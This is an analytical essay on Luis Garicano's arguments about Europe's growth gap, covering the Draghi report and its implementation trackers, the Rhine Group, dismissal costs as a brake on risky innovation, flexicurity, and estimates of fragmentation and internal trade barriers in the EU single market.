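# Luis Garicano on European competitiveness, the Draghi report and AI

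## Garicano, the Draghi report and Europe's growth gap

Luis Garicano is a Spanish economist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who writes about why Europe trails the United States and China in technology. He argues that European companies pay too much to close failed projects, that national rules still fragment the single market, and that EU lawmakers regulate new industries before they are established in Europe. He wants Europe to focus on using AI well instead of racing to build the most advanced models. His arguments resemble those in *The future of European competitiveness*, the report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, delivered to the European Commission in September 2024. The two men have worked together since August 2026 at the Rhine Group, a think tank that Draghi co-chairs and where Garicano is executive director.

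*The Constitution of Innovation* (Garicano, Holmström and Petit, 2025), a manifesto for EU reform, outlines Garicano's career. He took his doctorate at the University of Chicago and has held chairs there and at the LSE, where he is now professor of public policy. He studies how organisations use knowledge and how information technology and AI affect productivity and inequality. From 2019 to 2022 he sat in the European Parliament, where he led the delegation of the Spanish liberal party Ciudadanos and was vice-president for economic affairs of Renew Europe, the liberal group. He therefore has first-hand experience of the lawmaking he criticises.

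He also writes a weekly blog, Silicon Continent, with Pieter Garicano. On its front page they say it aims to work out why Europe grows and innovates less than America and Asia, especially in AI, and what might be done about it. Pieter is managing editor of *Works in Progress*, which is part of the payments company Stripe, and has promised not to write about Stripe's business on the blog. In June 2025 Luis alone signed a post on whether AI can solve Europe's problems, and he wrote another with Klaus Masuch about a book of theirs. Pieter signs some posts alone, and those are evidence only of his own views. Luis wrote the manifesto with Bengt Holmström, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2016 for his work on contracts, and Nicolas Petit, a professor of law at the European University Institute in Florence.

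### The gap

Garicano and colleagues take their growth figures from a paper that the economist Antonin Bergeaud wrote for a European Central Bank forum in 2024. Average income in the United States has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. The core European economies grew much faster than that after the war, then slowed from about 1980. Since 1995 they have grown by 1.1 percent a year, and since 2004 by only 0.7 percent. From 2004 to 2022, growth of 2 percent a year compounds to 43 percent, while growth of 0.7 percent compounds to 13 percent. By 2022 the relative gap in output per head between the two was as large as it had been in 1970.

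The series starts in 2004, shortly before the financial crisis, and some of the growth before the crisis was unsound. Garicano told Gascón (2024), in *La inteligencia artificial es un cambio que tenemos que abrazar*, that this was true of much of the boom in both Spain and the United States. But the bubble burst in America too, and on these figures American growth continued. The slowdown is also mainly among the older, richer EU members. Garicano and colleagues count the rise of Poland, Romania and Lithuania since 2000 among the great growth miracles of the past century.

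Draghi says that the technology sector largely explains the productivity gap between the EU and the US, because Europe missed most of the digital revolution that the internet brought. Garicano and Garicano quote this explanation at the head of their blog. Draghi also found that in fifty years nobody had built an EU company worth more than 100 billion euros from scratch, which excludes companies that grew out of older ones. These findings don't explain why Europe produced so few big technology companies even though it had engineers, savings and a large market. Garicano's work on failure, fragmentation and regulation tries to explain why.

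Garicano mostly tries to explain America's lead. The growth figures and the finding about technology both compare Europe with the United States. The manifesto describes China as a country that is getting richer and that adapts EU rules to its own government's ends. In an interview with Il Foglio, *The bicycle belongs to Draghi* (2026), Garicano spoke of Chinese overcapacity flooding European markets and asked for open trade with reciprocity, so that the same rules bind everyone. He has much less to say about how Chinese firms came to be ahead.

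### What Draghi proposed

In *Draghi's Report*, Draghi (2024) observed that Europe had worried about slow growth since the start of the century, but that successive strategies had not changed the trend. He attributed the widening gap with the US mainly to productivity, which had slowed more in Europe. *The Draghi report, two years on* (Díez Catalán, 2026) summarises the three aims of his programme: to close the innovation gap with the United States and China, to decarbonise the economy, and to make Europe more secure by reducing its dependence on others. The programme should also preserve the European social model, which is a large part of the case for reform because governments will struggle to pay for it without growth.

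Draghi's 400-page programme covers 20 policy areas, from electricity and medicines to cloud computing and AI, and he put the extra investment required at around 800 billion euros a year. According to Díez Catalán, the estimate has since risen to 1.2 trillion with defence included. Some of the money would pay for what Draghi calls European public goods, which he thinks are best funded through common debt. Bortoletto (2024), in *For Mario Draghi, a future-proof Europe will need joint funding (and debt)*, noted on the day of publication that many member states would find this hard to accept. Draghi also wanted member states to take more decisions by majority vote, so that a single government could block fewer of them.

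### Garicano's verdict

Garicano accepts the Draghi report's diagnosis but doubts that Europe needed another one. He and his colleagues place the report in a long series that includes the Cecchini report of 1988 on the cost of an unfinished market, the Sapir and Kok reports of 2004, Mario Monti's of 2010 and Enrico Letta's of 2024. They blame "a system that refuses to prioritise", and quote the job titles of European commissioners, which include animal welfare, youth, sport and intergenerational fairness. They propose that the Union pursue only prosperity for the foreseeable future, through six legal reforms that need no new treaty.

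That standard is awkward for a document with more than 550 recommendations. It also exposes a disagreement about climate policy. Draghi wanted a joint plan for decarbonisation and competitiveness. Garicano and colleagues stress that goals often conflict, and they complain that politicians promoted climate laws to the public as a source of jobs, as if fighting global warming had no economic cost. The two positions are compatible in principle, since one can admit a cost and still think it worth paying. But they lead to different priorities, which are the manifesto's subject.

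Luis and Draghi openly disagree about borrowing. Silicon Continent's *Focus on the micro not the macro* criticises Draghi for a lecture in Paris in which he acknowledged that red tape harms innovation but put more weight on EU borrowing than on urgent regulatory reform. The post argues that Europe has not been short of public spending, since national measures to shield consumers and firms from the energy crisis cost 651 billion euros in the sixteen months to January 2023. This is a weaker reply to Draghi than it looks, because subsidised energy bills are not investment. The spending shows that governments can find money in an emergency, but it is little guide to what the same money would do in power grids or research. Luis does not necessarily oppose common European debt as such. In mid-2025 he signed a Silicon Continent post, "The €5 Trillion Question", about how Europe can create its own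 Treasury market. Such a market could in principle replace national bonds with common ones without any government spending more.

Garicano and Draghi also differ on industrial policy, at least in emphasis. Banco de España's *The Draghi report* describes Draghi's measures, taken together, as an industrial development strategy for Europe. Garicano and colleagues list subsidies among the barriers that protect established firms from new ones, and want such barriers removed.

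Garicano told Il Foglio that Europe turned to reform after the Draghi report, but lost momentum when Donald Trump's election and the wars diverted its attention. He blamed the member states as well as the Commission. Draghi made a similar complaint in a May 2026 speech, which Díez Catalán quotes. He said that leaders have enough ambition and that the problem is "what happens after ambition enters the machinery", where committees dilute and delay it.

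### How much the EU has carried out

The best-known figure, 11 percent, comes from the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank. *The 11% that shook Brussels* (Nestoras, 2025), by EPIC's founding director, describes how experts judge the progress of 383 recommendations under a common coding scheme with peer review. Every recommendation has the same weight, so a minor guideline counts for as much as a capital markets union. In September 2025 EPIC classed 11.2 percent as complete. Eunews (2025) reported that a further 20.1 percent were partly implemented and 46 percent were in progress. By July 2026, according to the EPIC data that Díez Catalán uses, 16 percent were complete, 26 percent were partly implemented and 42 percent were in progress.

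Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, 30 percent, based on a different count. The Paris think tank extracted 567 recommendations and compared each with the measures that the EU and its members had taken up to 1 May 2026. It gives partial credit when the adopted measure departs from Draghi's wording, and more weight to recommendations that need a harder legal procedure. The count covers the adoption of legal texts, not their effects. A recommendation for a public fund counts as complete once legislators have adopted the fund, however little money they put in it.

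The two numbers do not show a rise from 11 to 30 percent, because EPIC's 11 percent excludes partly implemented measures. With those included, EPIC's figure was already 31 percent in September 2025 and reached 42 percent in July 2026. Institut Montaigne argues that Europe is not far behind Draghi's own timetable, which allowed 33 months on average, and expects 60 percent by the end of 2027. But two-thirds of the progress it found consists of steps that the Commission could take without agreement among all the member states. Of the more substantial reforms, 3 percent were fully in place, mostly in defence. It found no progress on joint debt or national vetoes. A third tracker, by the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, ignores announcements and scores only execution. Its score was 26 percent in September 2026, with none of thirty key policies fully carried out (Vasques, 2026, *EU falls short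 on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*).

These counts only partly support Garicano's explanation that the agenda lost momentum because crises distracted Europe. In 2024 analysts rated defence the hardest area to reform, yet the share of defence measures fully or partly in place rose from 22 to 53 percent between September 2025 and July 2026. Díez Catalán attributes the rise to doubts about Trump's commitment to NATO, so in defence the crises sped up reform. Energy, where barely 1 percent of measures were complete, hardly moved. The evidence on public money is more favourable to the blog's argument. According to the same analysis, 53 percent of Draghi's proposals, and 92 percent of those for simpler regulation, need no new public investment, so much of the agenda could go ahead while governments continue to disagree about debt.

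### The Rhine Group

The Rhine Group is an attempt to restart the agenda. According to Eurometal's *Rhine Group*, it launched on 24 August 2026 with Draghi and Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, as co-chairs. Il Foglio's *Economists and start-up founders to reform the EU* (2026) reports that it is based in Geneva. The 54 original members included the Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Holmström, the former French finance minister Bruno Le Maire, company founders and investors, the publisher of *Le Monde*, and the editors of *The Economist* and the *Financial Times*. Members discuss research papers they have read beforehand. According to the group's founding statement, the discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

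In a social media post, quoted in Spanish in *Mario Draghi y el oro del Rin* (Obiols, 2026), Garicano announced the Rhine Group as a body of policymakers, economists and entrepreneurs who would promote European reforms and "la agenda Draghi". "We want Europe to be an innovation superpower," he said in Euronews' *Draghi's new Rhine Group wants to fix Europe. But how?* (2026). He told Il Foglio that academics can analyse a problem but risk proposing grand ideas that nobody knows how to carry out, so the group also needs entrepreneurs and people who have tried to pass reforms. Garicano now comments on the Draghi report as a close colleague of Draghi, so the manifesto, published nine months before the group's launch, is better evidence of his independent view.

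The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno published the fullest criticism, *Whose Europe Is Draghi's Rhine Group Building?* (Alemanno, 2026), three days after the launch. He agrees that Europe is falling behind and that much of Draghi's agenda has stalled, but denies that it stalled for lack of evidence. Common borrowing, subsidies and simpler rules all shift power and money between countries and social groups, and a forum that treats them as work for the right experts "mistakes political disagreement for an expertise or leadership deficit". He argues that a closed group cannot settle in private what kind of economy Europeans want. He also objects to the founders' opening statistic, that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies are European, because anyone who defines the failure that way has already chosen bigger companies as the solution.

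He also criticised the membership. Only one member came from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later, and labour and consumer groups lacked the presence that bankers and investors had. Collison is also a director of Meta, although Europe's reliance on platforms from abroad is one of the group's concerns. The Irish Times column *Europe does not need Patrick Collison to fix it* (2026) questioned Collison's qualifications to reimagine the bloc.

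The group did respond to criticism of its geography, and by 7 September it had invited four more members with roots in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Four new members join Mario Draghi's Rhine Group* (2026). They are two technology entrepreneurs, a manager at a defence start-up and a Harvard economist, so the balance between business and labour did not change. Garicano had already partly answered the charge of deregulation when he told Il Foglio that the word is controversial and that he objects to duplication, where national rules are added to European ones. His own manifesto gives Alemanno some support on the central question of who gets to decide. If goals conflict, as Garicano and colleagues insist, then putting growth first is a political choice rather than a technical one, even if it is called "pragmatism, not ideology".

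Contu (2026), in *Rhine Group, sessione inaugurale dal 20 al 23 settembre a Baden-Baden*, reported that the group planned its first session for 20 to 23 September in Baden-Baden. The Chatham House Rule would let members describe what they heard there without naming anyone, but public accounts of the session are hard to find. Two days after the session was due to end, Alemanno (2026), in *Rhine Group*, repeated for German readers his objection that a private club had taken on work that belongs to public institutions.

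## Why the cost of failure keeps European firms from risky bets

Employment protection legislation, which governs when and at what cost a company may dismiss workers, usually comes up in debates about unemployment. Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste, two French entrepreneurs, argue that it also explains much of Europe's lag in technology. Most attempts at a new technology fail, and a company that gives up on one must pay to dismiss the people it hired. If dismissals cost far more in Germany than in California, a project worth starting in California may not be worth starting in Germany.

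The argument rests on estimates by Coatanlem and Coste. Pieter Garicano, who presents failure cost as the main difference between Europe and California, developed it in Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* in late 2024 and at greater length in Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla* (2026). Luis has adopted it more briefly, treating failure cost as one cause among several. *The smart second mover*, which he wrote with Saa-Requejo, a co-author from asset management, mentions labour markets that "make failure prohibitively expensive" alongside costly energy, slow planning and heavy regulation. In their manifesto, Luis and his colleagues ask for "flexible labor rules" and faster bankruptcy, but none of their six legal reforms concerns dismissal.

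### A worked example

Pieter's blog post compares two large companies, one in California and one in Germany, that are considering the same project. It needs an investment of 15 million dollars and has a one in five chance of earning 100 million. If it fails, restructuring costs 1 million in California and 10 million in Germany. Write p for the chance of success, G for the gain, I for the investment and C for the cost of failure. The expected value is then

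pG − I − (1 − p)C.

In California this comes to 20 − 15 − 0.8, a profit of 4.2 million. In Germany it comes to 20 − 15 − 8, a loss of 3 million. The German company should turn the project down even if its managers like risk as much as the Californians do.

The project breaks even when its chance of success, p, equals (I + C)/(G + C), which is about 16 percent in California and 23 percent in Germany. Failure costs 9 million more in Germany, so the expected German handicap is 9(1 − p) million. That is 0.9 million for a safe improvement with a 90 percent chance of success, but 7.2 million for a project with a 20 percent chance. According to this argument, that difference is why Europe can have excellent carmakers and machine builders but few software giants.

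The result also depends on the size of the payoff. If success brought 200 million instead of 100 million, the German project would have an expected profit of 17 million. Failure costs therefore rule out risky projects that are only moderately profitable in America, but matter much less for a project that might become the next Google. The German project in the original example loses money on average only if failure costs more than 6.25 million, so the result depends heavily on whether dismissal in Germany really costs ten times as much.

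### What dismissals cost

The tenfold figure comes from Coatanlem and Coste (2024), in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*. They based it on their own experience of running technology businesses, talks with executives and a few published cases. Microsoft, for example, paid about 5.9 months of median pay for each of the 10,000 people it dismissed in 2023, while SAP, the German software company, set aside more than three years' pay per person in Europe. Besides severance, their estimate included the money a company loses while it negotiates with unions. But the numerical example in the same brief used a ratio of six, assuming 4 months of pay in the United States and 24 in Europe.

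A year later, Coatanlem and Coste collected better data for *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025), which examined about 250 restructuring plans at listed companies, each with more than 100 layoffs. They took the number of layoffs mostly from a European database of press reports and the cost from annual reports, then divided the cost per dismissed worker by the company's average salary. The German chipmaker Infineon, for instance, reported 140 million euros for 500 layoffs, or 280,000 euros each, about 50 months of its average pay. Coatanlem and Coste dropped the cases they did not trust and weighted the rest by the number of layoffs.

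| Country | Months of pay per dismissed worker | Plans used |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 63 | 12 |
| Italy | 52 | 16 |
| France | 38 | 15 |
| Germany | 31 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 13 |
| Sweden | 10 | 16 |
| United States | 7 | 22 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 2.5 | a handful |

The German figure is about 4.4 times the American one. With a failure cost of 4.4 million, the German project in Pieter's example earns about 1.5 million instead of losing money. In a 2026 article, Pieter uses the lower ratio and writes that dismissal costs large companies four times more in Germany and France than in America.

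The true ratio could be higher. American technology companies pay only about 3 to 5 months, which would put the ratio between six and ten, although this compares them with German firms of all kinds. The most convincing single case is Vallourec, a French company that reported its costs by country. It paid 38 months in France, 25 and 39 months in two German plans, and 2.3 months in the United States.

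Other choices exaggerate the gap. Dismissed workers in Europe may be older and better paid than the average employee, in which case dividing by average pay overstates the cost. American pay includes stock options, which makes each American layoff look cheaper when its cost is measured in months of pay. The Danish average counts several layoff plans as free because the companies reported no cost, and the Swiss average relies partly on global layoffs at the bank UBS, of which perhaps a third were in Switzerland. A large gap between Germany and America would remain after all these corrections, but the Danish and Swiss figures are much less reliable.

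The formula also leaves out the time restructuring takes. In about 170 German restructuring plans, companies expected the process to take 4.3 years on average, while Microsoft finished its 2023 layoffs within about ten weeks. Many European countries also give dismissed workers priority for similar new jobs for some months, so companies often freeze hiring. A company that wants to replace one kind of engineer with another can lose two or three years, which in a new market may cost more than the severance.

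In Coatanlem and Coste's own example, a German company still loses money at the lower ratio. A company starts five software projects at 20 million each. Four fail, and the fifth is worth 400 million. Closing each failure costs 19 million in America and 85 million in Germany, so the American company earns 224 million and the German one loses 40 million. But 85 million is the cost of dismissing the staff of a business with 100 million in yearly revenue and a payroll of about 40 million. A project that has cost only 20 million cannot have employed that many people for long. If each failed project had half that staff, the German company would earn 130 million.

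### Effects on what companies invest in

If the argument is right, Europe should be weak in risky industries and strong in safe ones, and broadly it is. In 2022 European companies, including British and Swiss ones, invested 54 billion euros in technology research, against 300 billion by American companies. In all other industries the Europeans invested slightly more, 238 billion to 226 billion. A general European dislike of research or risk would not explain this pattern, but anything that hurts software in particular, such as the difficulty of growing quickly across 27 countries, could also explain it.

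Coatanlem and Coste also plotted their dismissal costs against research spending by each country's technology and biotech companies, as a share of GDP. Their trend line accounts for 93 percent of the variation between countries (an R² of 0.93). But the comparison covers only about ten countries, and it credits research to a company's home country even when the laboratories are abroad, so Switzerland is credited with the worldwide research of Roche and Novartis. The pattern also doesn't hold between Britain and Germany, which both spend 0.6 percent of GDP even though dismissal costs little more than half as much in Britain.

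Their evidence from Denmark has a similar problem. Danish companies' research spending rose by 125 percent in the eight years after labour reforms began in 1994, compared with 60 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Germany. Finland did equally well without the Danish system. The reforms also dealt mainly with training and job search for the unemployed, so they are a poor test of what happens when dismissal becomes cheaper.

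Academic models support a more moderate version of the argument. Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind (2016) modelled firms that choose between a safe technology and a risky one and must pay to dismiss workers. According to Coatanlem and Coste, the results show that dismissal costs hardly affect productivity where risk is low, but open a productivity gap of roughly 10 percent where risk is high. The model assumes a cost ratio of about five, so the effect does not depend on the tenfold estimate. Cette, Lopez and Mairesse (2018) simulated a move to American rules. Pieter reports that "R&D intensity" would rise by 54 percent in France, 41 percent in Italy and 33 percent in Germany. This measure is the stock of research capital relative to labour, so these figures are not increases in annual research spending.

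Science|Business notes that some earlier studies found that protection against unfair dismissal can encourage innovation. The two findings are compatible, since Griffith and Macartney (2014) found that stricter protection can increase the total number of patents while multinational companies still place their most radical work in countries where protection is weak. Secure workers have good reason to learn their employer's products in depth and improve them. Saint-Paul (2002) likewise argued that countries with strict protection specialise in mature products, but he did not think this necessarily lowers their growth. Job protection can therefore explain Europe's growth gap only if new products have become more valuable than better versions of old ones, which the American technology boom makes plausible.

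Pieter's best company example is Audi, which closed its Brussels factory after its electric Q8 E-Tron sold badly. Audi agreed to pay 610 million euros in severance, which was over 200,000 euros per employee and more than it lost by writing off the factory's assets. Its executives have indicated that they would build a future E-Tron in Mexico. Volkswagen fits the argument less well. It put 50 billion dollars into electric cars even though it had guaranteed its German factory jobs since 1994, and Pieter partly blames complacent managers and bad software for the result. Ford and General Motors also failed to match Tesla, although they could dismiss workers cheaply.

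### Venture capital

Tesla was a start-up, so the argument also has to explain why Europe produces so few companies like it. *Income, sovereignty, and cohesion* (Herbertson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that European venture capital investment averaged 0.3 percent of GDP in the decade to 2024, less than a third of the American level. Pieter thinks European funds invest less because they expect to earn less, which he sees as a rational response to failure costs rather than a cultural fear of risk.

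Most European countries exempt small companies from the strictest dismissal rules, so the effect has to be indirect. Coatanlem and Coste trace it through the sale of successful start-ups. A fund might invest in ten companies and make nearly all its money when it sells one of them, often to a large corporation. The buyer knows that it may have to dismiss the staff one day and offers less. If buyers deduct half the potential restructuring cost, the authors calculate, European funds should earn about four percentage points less a year than American ones. The actual gap was about five points, with median returns of 4.4 percent in Europe and 9.4 percent in the United States for funds started between 1998 and 2022. (Pieter's post gives the period as 1998 to 2018.)

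This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction depends on how a start-up's price compares with its wage bill. The 2024 brief's illustration values a technology business at one year's revenue, so the deduction takes 30 percent off the price in Europe and 5 percent in America. For an investor who holds the company for eight years, the difference is about four percentage points of annual return. The 2025 paper's illustration values a software business at four years' revenue, which reduces the deductions to about 11 and 2 percent and the difference in annual return to about one point. The most successful start-ups, whose sales matter most to a fund, often sell for even higher multiples of revenue, which would make the difference smaller still.

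A venture investor made a related objection in a comment under Pieter's post. Venture returns come mainly from a few large wins, and limited liability means that investors in a bankrupt start-up lose only what they put in. A large company that closes a division, however, has to pay the dismissed staff from its other divisions' profits. The argument that the cost of failure discourages risky bets is therefore much stronger for large companies than for founders and their investors.

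The cost of failure can still affect founders in other ways. The same investor pointed out that people with ten years at a company give up a large severance entitlement if they leave to join a start-up, so many stay. A start-up that succeeds also comes under the rules for large companies. In 2024 employees of Bird, a Dutch messaging company, complained that it had no works council (an elected body that represents staff) although it had long passed the threshold of 50 employees. Its founder moved the company to New York, Singapore and Dubai. If large European companies avoid risky projects, they will also buy fewer start-ups. The United States accounted for 79 percent of the start-up acquisitions that the database Crunchbase recorded between 2012 and 2016.

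### Other explanations

Pieter wrote his blog post in reply to Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur who had asked in the *Financial Times* whether the EU could build a trillion-dollar company. Hogarth blamed a shortage of experienced founders, a lack of "audacious capital" for ambitious companies, and the sale of too many companies to American buyers. Pieter regards the shortages of founders and capital as symptoms of high failure costs. Even if those costs caused the shortages, the shortages can now persist without them. A country with few large technology companies has few people who know how to build one, and making it cheaper to dismiss workers would not quickly change that. Herbertson and colleagues also cite evidence that people start more companies when they expect to find venture capital, so a shortage of capital can itself reduce the number of new companies.

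Herbertson and colleagues agree with much of Pieter's argument. They think venture capital is weak mainly because Europe has too few promising companies to attract investment, and they cite Coatanlem and Coste on the cost of restructuring. But they see labour law as one of several obstacles that reinforce each other, so removing one would achieve little while the others remain. Europe's stock markets are small and fragmented, its universities struggle to attract the best researchers, and it lacks innovative cities of six to ten million people like those in America.

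Coatanlem and Coste were closer to this view in 2024, when they called lighter employment protection a necessary but not sufficient condition for a European Silicon Valley. In 2025 they wrote that cutting the cost of failure "could also be sufficient to close the innovation gap", because Denmark and Switzerland do well despite small home markets. The new data do not justify the stronger claim. Herbertson and colleagues reply that cities such as Copenhagen and Zurich are highly innovative but cannot match the scale of American centres, and the best-known Danish and Swiss successes are in medicines rather than software.

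Pieter points out that California also has high taxes, expensive housing and costly energy, so these alone cannot prevent the rise of a company like Tesla or Waymo, Google's sister company that runs driverless taxis. But California differs from Germany in more than its dismissal law, since it also has a huge home market, deep capital markets and fifty years of accumulated expertise.

### Flexicurity and its costs

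Draghi accepted the argument, but only briefly. He wrote that higher restructuring costs put EU companies at a "huge disadvantage" in highly innovative sectors where the winner takes most of the market. The sentence is on page 244 of the report's second part, according to Coatanlem and Coste, who had advised him to address the subject. As Pieter reads the report, Draghi does not mention the problem again. This may be partly because member states control most dismissal law. The European Commission said in January 2025 that its planned 28th regime, an optional European company law, would reduce the cost of failure, including through labour law. Coatanlem and Coste doubt that national governments would agree to that.

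Their model is Danish "flexicurity", which combines easy dismissal with generous support for the unemployed. Danish employers must give notice and consult staff, but courts do not question their business reasons for layoffs. Workers who have paid into an unemployment fund can receive up to 90 percent of their previous pay, below a ceiling, for up to two years. The government also spends about 2 percent of GDP on retraining and rehiring. According to the blog Conversable Economist, companies therefore bear a fairly small share of the cost of adjustment, and the state helps with the rest. Governments with strained budgets may find that hard to copy. Herbertson and colleagues name the Netherlands alongside Denmark as the best example of flexicurity, but dismissals in the Netherlands cost as much as in Germany, and much of the flexibility comes from the third of workers on temporary contracts.

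Because few voters in France or Italy would give up their job protection, Coatanlem and Coste propose to loosen the rules only for the top 5 to 10 percent of earners. In Germany the top tenth starts at 6,079 euros a month, and most research staff at large companies earn at least that much. A 2019 German law already made it easier for major banks to dismiss highly paid risk-takers. High earners usually find new jobs quickly, but Danish benefits would protect them less well than the paper suggests. Their paper gives the monthly ceiling as roughly 21,000 euros, but it is about 21,000 kroner, or less than 3,000 euros.

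Pieter identified another problem with the threshold, which would act as a huge tax on workers whose pay rose above it. Severance in Europe is often about a month's pay for each year of service, up to about twelve months. A German engineer with twelve years of service who accepted a small raise past the threshold could therefore lose protection worth some 70,000 euros. Such workers would have a reason to avoid the most productive companies, which pay the most. In his later article, Pieter suggested letting high earners opt out of protection instead. That would remove the automatic penalty, although employers could still make opting out a condition of the job.

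Neither version would have helped Audi much in Brussels. Most factory workers earn less than the threshold, so closing a car plant would cost about as much as before. The targeted reform is better suited to software and drug research, where most staff are highly paid, than to the car industry, which Pieter uses to make his case.

Even this limited reform faces political resistance. In an Italian referendum in June 2025, 89 percent of voters wanted stricter labour rules, though turnout was only about 30 percent. Herbertson and colleagues note that larger countries have discussed flexicurity since the 1990s and made little progress, because workers with secure jobs would give up that security for growth that may never benefit them. They think voters will accept such a reform only as part of a wider programme that gives them good reason to expect that growth.

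## Regulation and the unfinished single market

The EU can do little about dismissal law, but Luis Garicano's other explanations concern rules that it makes or fails to enforce. He argues that EU rules usually add to national rules instead of replacing them, so a company that expands beyond its home country may face 27 legal systems. He also argues that compliance is largely a fixed cost, which is harder for a start-up to bear than for Google.

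Suppose complying with a rule costs 200,000 euros a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 20 percent of revenue for a start-up with sales of 1 million euros, but 0.02 percent for a company with sales of 1 billion. If each country has its own version of the rule, the start-up pays again in each country it enters. One strict European law could therefore cost a growing company less than 27 mild national ones if it replaced them, but Garicano argues that European laws usually don't.

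### Blocked goods and overlapping rules

Under mutual recognition, a product lawfully sold in one member state may be sold in all. The principle comes from a 1979 European Court of Justice ruling that Germany could not keep out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for having too little alcohol. The liqueur had 15 to 20 percent, and Germany required at least 25 percent. Governments may still block products on grounds such as public health. In *The Myth of the Single Market*, Garicano (2025) argues that these exceptions do great damage because a company that contests one faces years of litigation.

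Denmark, for example, blocked 18 Kellogg's cereals and bars in 2004 because of their added vitamins and minerals. France demanded a laboratory carbon test on every batch of renewable diesel that BP imported from Rotterdam, but exempted the same fuel when it came from a French refinery. The paint maker AkzoNobel keeps separate stocks for France, Spain and Italy, because each country wants its own recycling mark and a one-litre tin has too little space for all three.

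These cases call for different remedies. The French test discriminated against imports, so faster courts would help. But Garicano and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their manifesto that an EU judgment allowed Denmark to block the cereals on health grounds. Only a common European rule on added vitamins would have settled that dispute. Yet Garicano ended his post by calling for a return to mutual recognition and said that Europe must not aspire to have the same rules everywhere. Six months later, the manifesto proposed uniform EU regulations as its first reform. The two positions are consistent only if the EU makes few common rules and leaves everything else to mutual recognition, which is roughly what the manifesto proposes.

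Common rules can also leave national rules in place. A French bank in Belgium must satisfy French, Belgian and European supervisors. In 2022 the Austrian, French and Italian data protection authorities each ruled against websites that used Google Analytics, which remained legal elsewhere. Garicano concludes that a publisher now needs separate systems for the three countries. But the three authorities agreed, so one compliant system could have served for all of them. The rulings are better evidence that companies may have to wait for one authority after another to interpret a single regulation.

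Garicano also cites the Draghi report's count of about 90 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, or about ten regulators per EU country. These regulators do different jobs, and few companies deal with all of them, so the count indicates complexity but doesn't measure its cost.

His evidence on enforcement is more systematic. In the year to December 2024, the European Commission opened 173 single market cases against member states, about a quarter as many as a decade earlier. The average case lasts almost four years, and governments then take another five years to comply with a court ruling. Garicano thinks the Commission avoids confronting governments because it needs their support for its plans in defence, housing and foreign policy. The delays explain why a small company would give up, though they do not prove that violations are as common as before.

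### Why the rules accumulate

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* explains the growth of EU law through the incentives of the people who write it. The EU cannot tax directly and its budget is about 1 percent of its members' income, so an ambitious official has little money to spend. Someone in charge of housing policy, where the EU has few powers, can earn a promotion to competition or trade by getting a law passed. Members of the European Parliament willingly help because legislating is their job, and national ministers also want to be seen to act. To repeal the law later, the people who negotiated its details would have to admit a mistake.

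This account is plausible for laws such as the GDPR, but it doesn't explain the paint tins. National politicians, who have large budgets, wrote the French, Spanish and Italian recycling rules. Bini Smaghi (2025), in *Who's to Blame for the EU's "Internal Tariffs"?*, points out that governments complain about barriers they enforce themselves. Reforming incentives in Brussels would not remove those barriers.

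EU lawmakers also had a strategic reason to regulate early, the "Brussels effect". This is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad, often because multinationals find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. Garicano and colleagues object that the United States has not adopted EU rules. That is a good reply to anyone who expected Washington to copy Brussels, but it doesn't refute Bradford's point about companies. Their argument about fixed costs is stronger, because European companies would gain no advantage from a European rule that spread worldwide if their larger rivals could comply with it more cheaply.

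### The 44 percent tariff

The most quoted measure of fragmentation comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its *Europe's Integration Imperative* (2025) estimates that trade barriers within Europe are equivalent to a tariff of 44 percent on manufactured goods and 110 percent on services. Garicano and Draghi have both used the estimate, and Garicano compared it with Donald Trump's tariffs. But the IMF's researchers inferred the barriers from how little European countries trade with each other, rather than adding up the costs of regulation.

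The blogger glozematrix, in *Claims about the EU’s internal trade barriers are overblown*, describes the method. A "gravity" model predicts trade from the size of two economies and the obstacles between them. The researchers compared trade across borders with trade inside each country, and allowed for distance, shared borders, language and similar legal traditions. They treated the remaining shortfall as a barrier and converted it into a tariff. In a simple version of such a model, let r be actual cross-border trade as a fraction of what it would be without the barrier, and let ε describe how strongly buyers react to prices. The equivalent tariff t is then

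t = r^(−1/ε) − 1.

Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, reports that regions in the same country trade four times as much in goods with each other as regions in different EU countries do. If barriers alone explained that difference, the equivalent tariff would depend on how strongly buyers are assumed to respond to price differences, measured by the elasticity ε. The tariff would be 32 percent if ε is 5, but 19 percent if ε is 8.

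It also depends on why people buy local products. Bini Smaghi (2025), in *Europe's Internal Tariffs*, notes that Italians mostly drink Italian wine and the French mostly French wine, which the model counts as a barrier between the two countries. The services figures include a barrier of about 190 percent for real estate, although most people want a home near their work and family. *Europe's Productivity Weakness* (Adilbish, Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2025), the source of the estimate, warns that the model cannot separate such preferences from other obstacles and that its figures are "upper bounds". Garicano's post and the manifesto leave out that warning.

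By contrast, the trade economists Keith Head and Thierry Mayer found in 2021, in a passage that Bini Smaghi quotes, that border costs for goods among the fifteen older EU members had fallen to the levels estimated for American states. They answered the newer claim in a column titled *No, the EU does not impose a 45% tariff on itself* (Head and Mayer, 2025). Part of the disagreement is about which countries to count, since the IMF's average covers 28, including Britain and the newer members in the east.

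The IMF also estimated a 15 percent barrier between American states, according to Conversable Economist's *Europe's Internal Trade Barriers* (2025). Relative to that baseline, the extra European barrier is about 25 percent (1.44 divided by 1.15), and some of that reflects differences of taste. The ECB (2025) has also used a gravity model, and its president, Christine Lagarde, cites barriers of about 65 percent for goods and 100 percent for services. But these figures also include consumer preferences, according to a footnote to her speech, so they do not resolve the objection.

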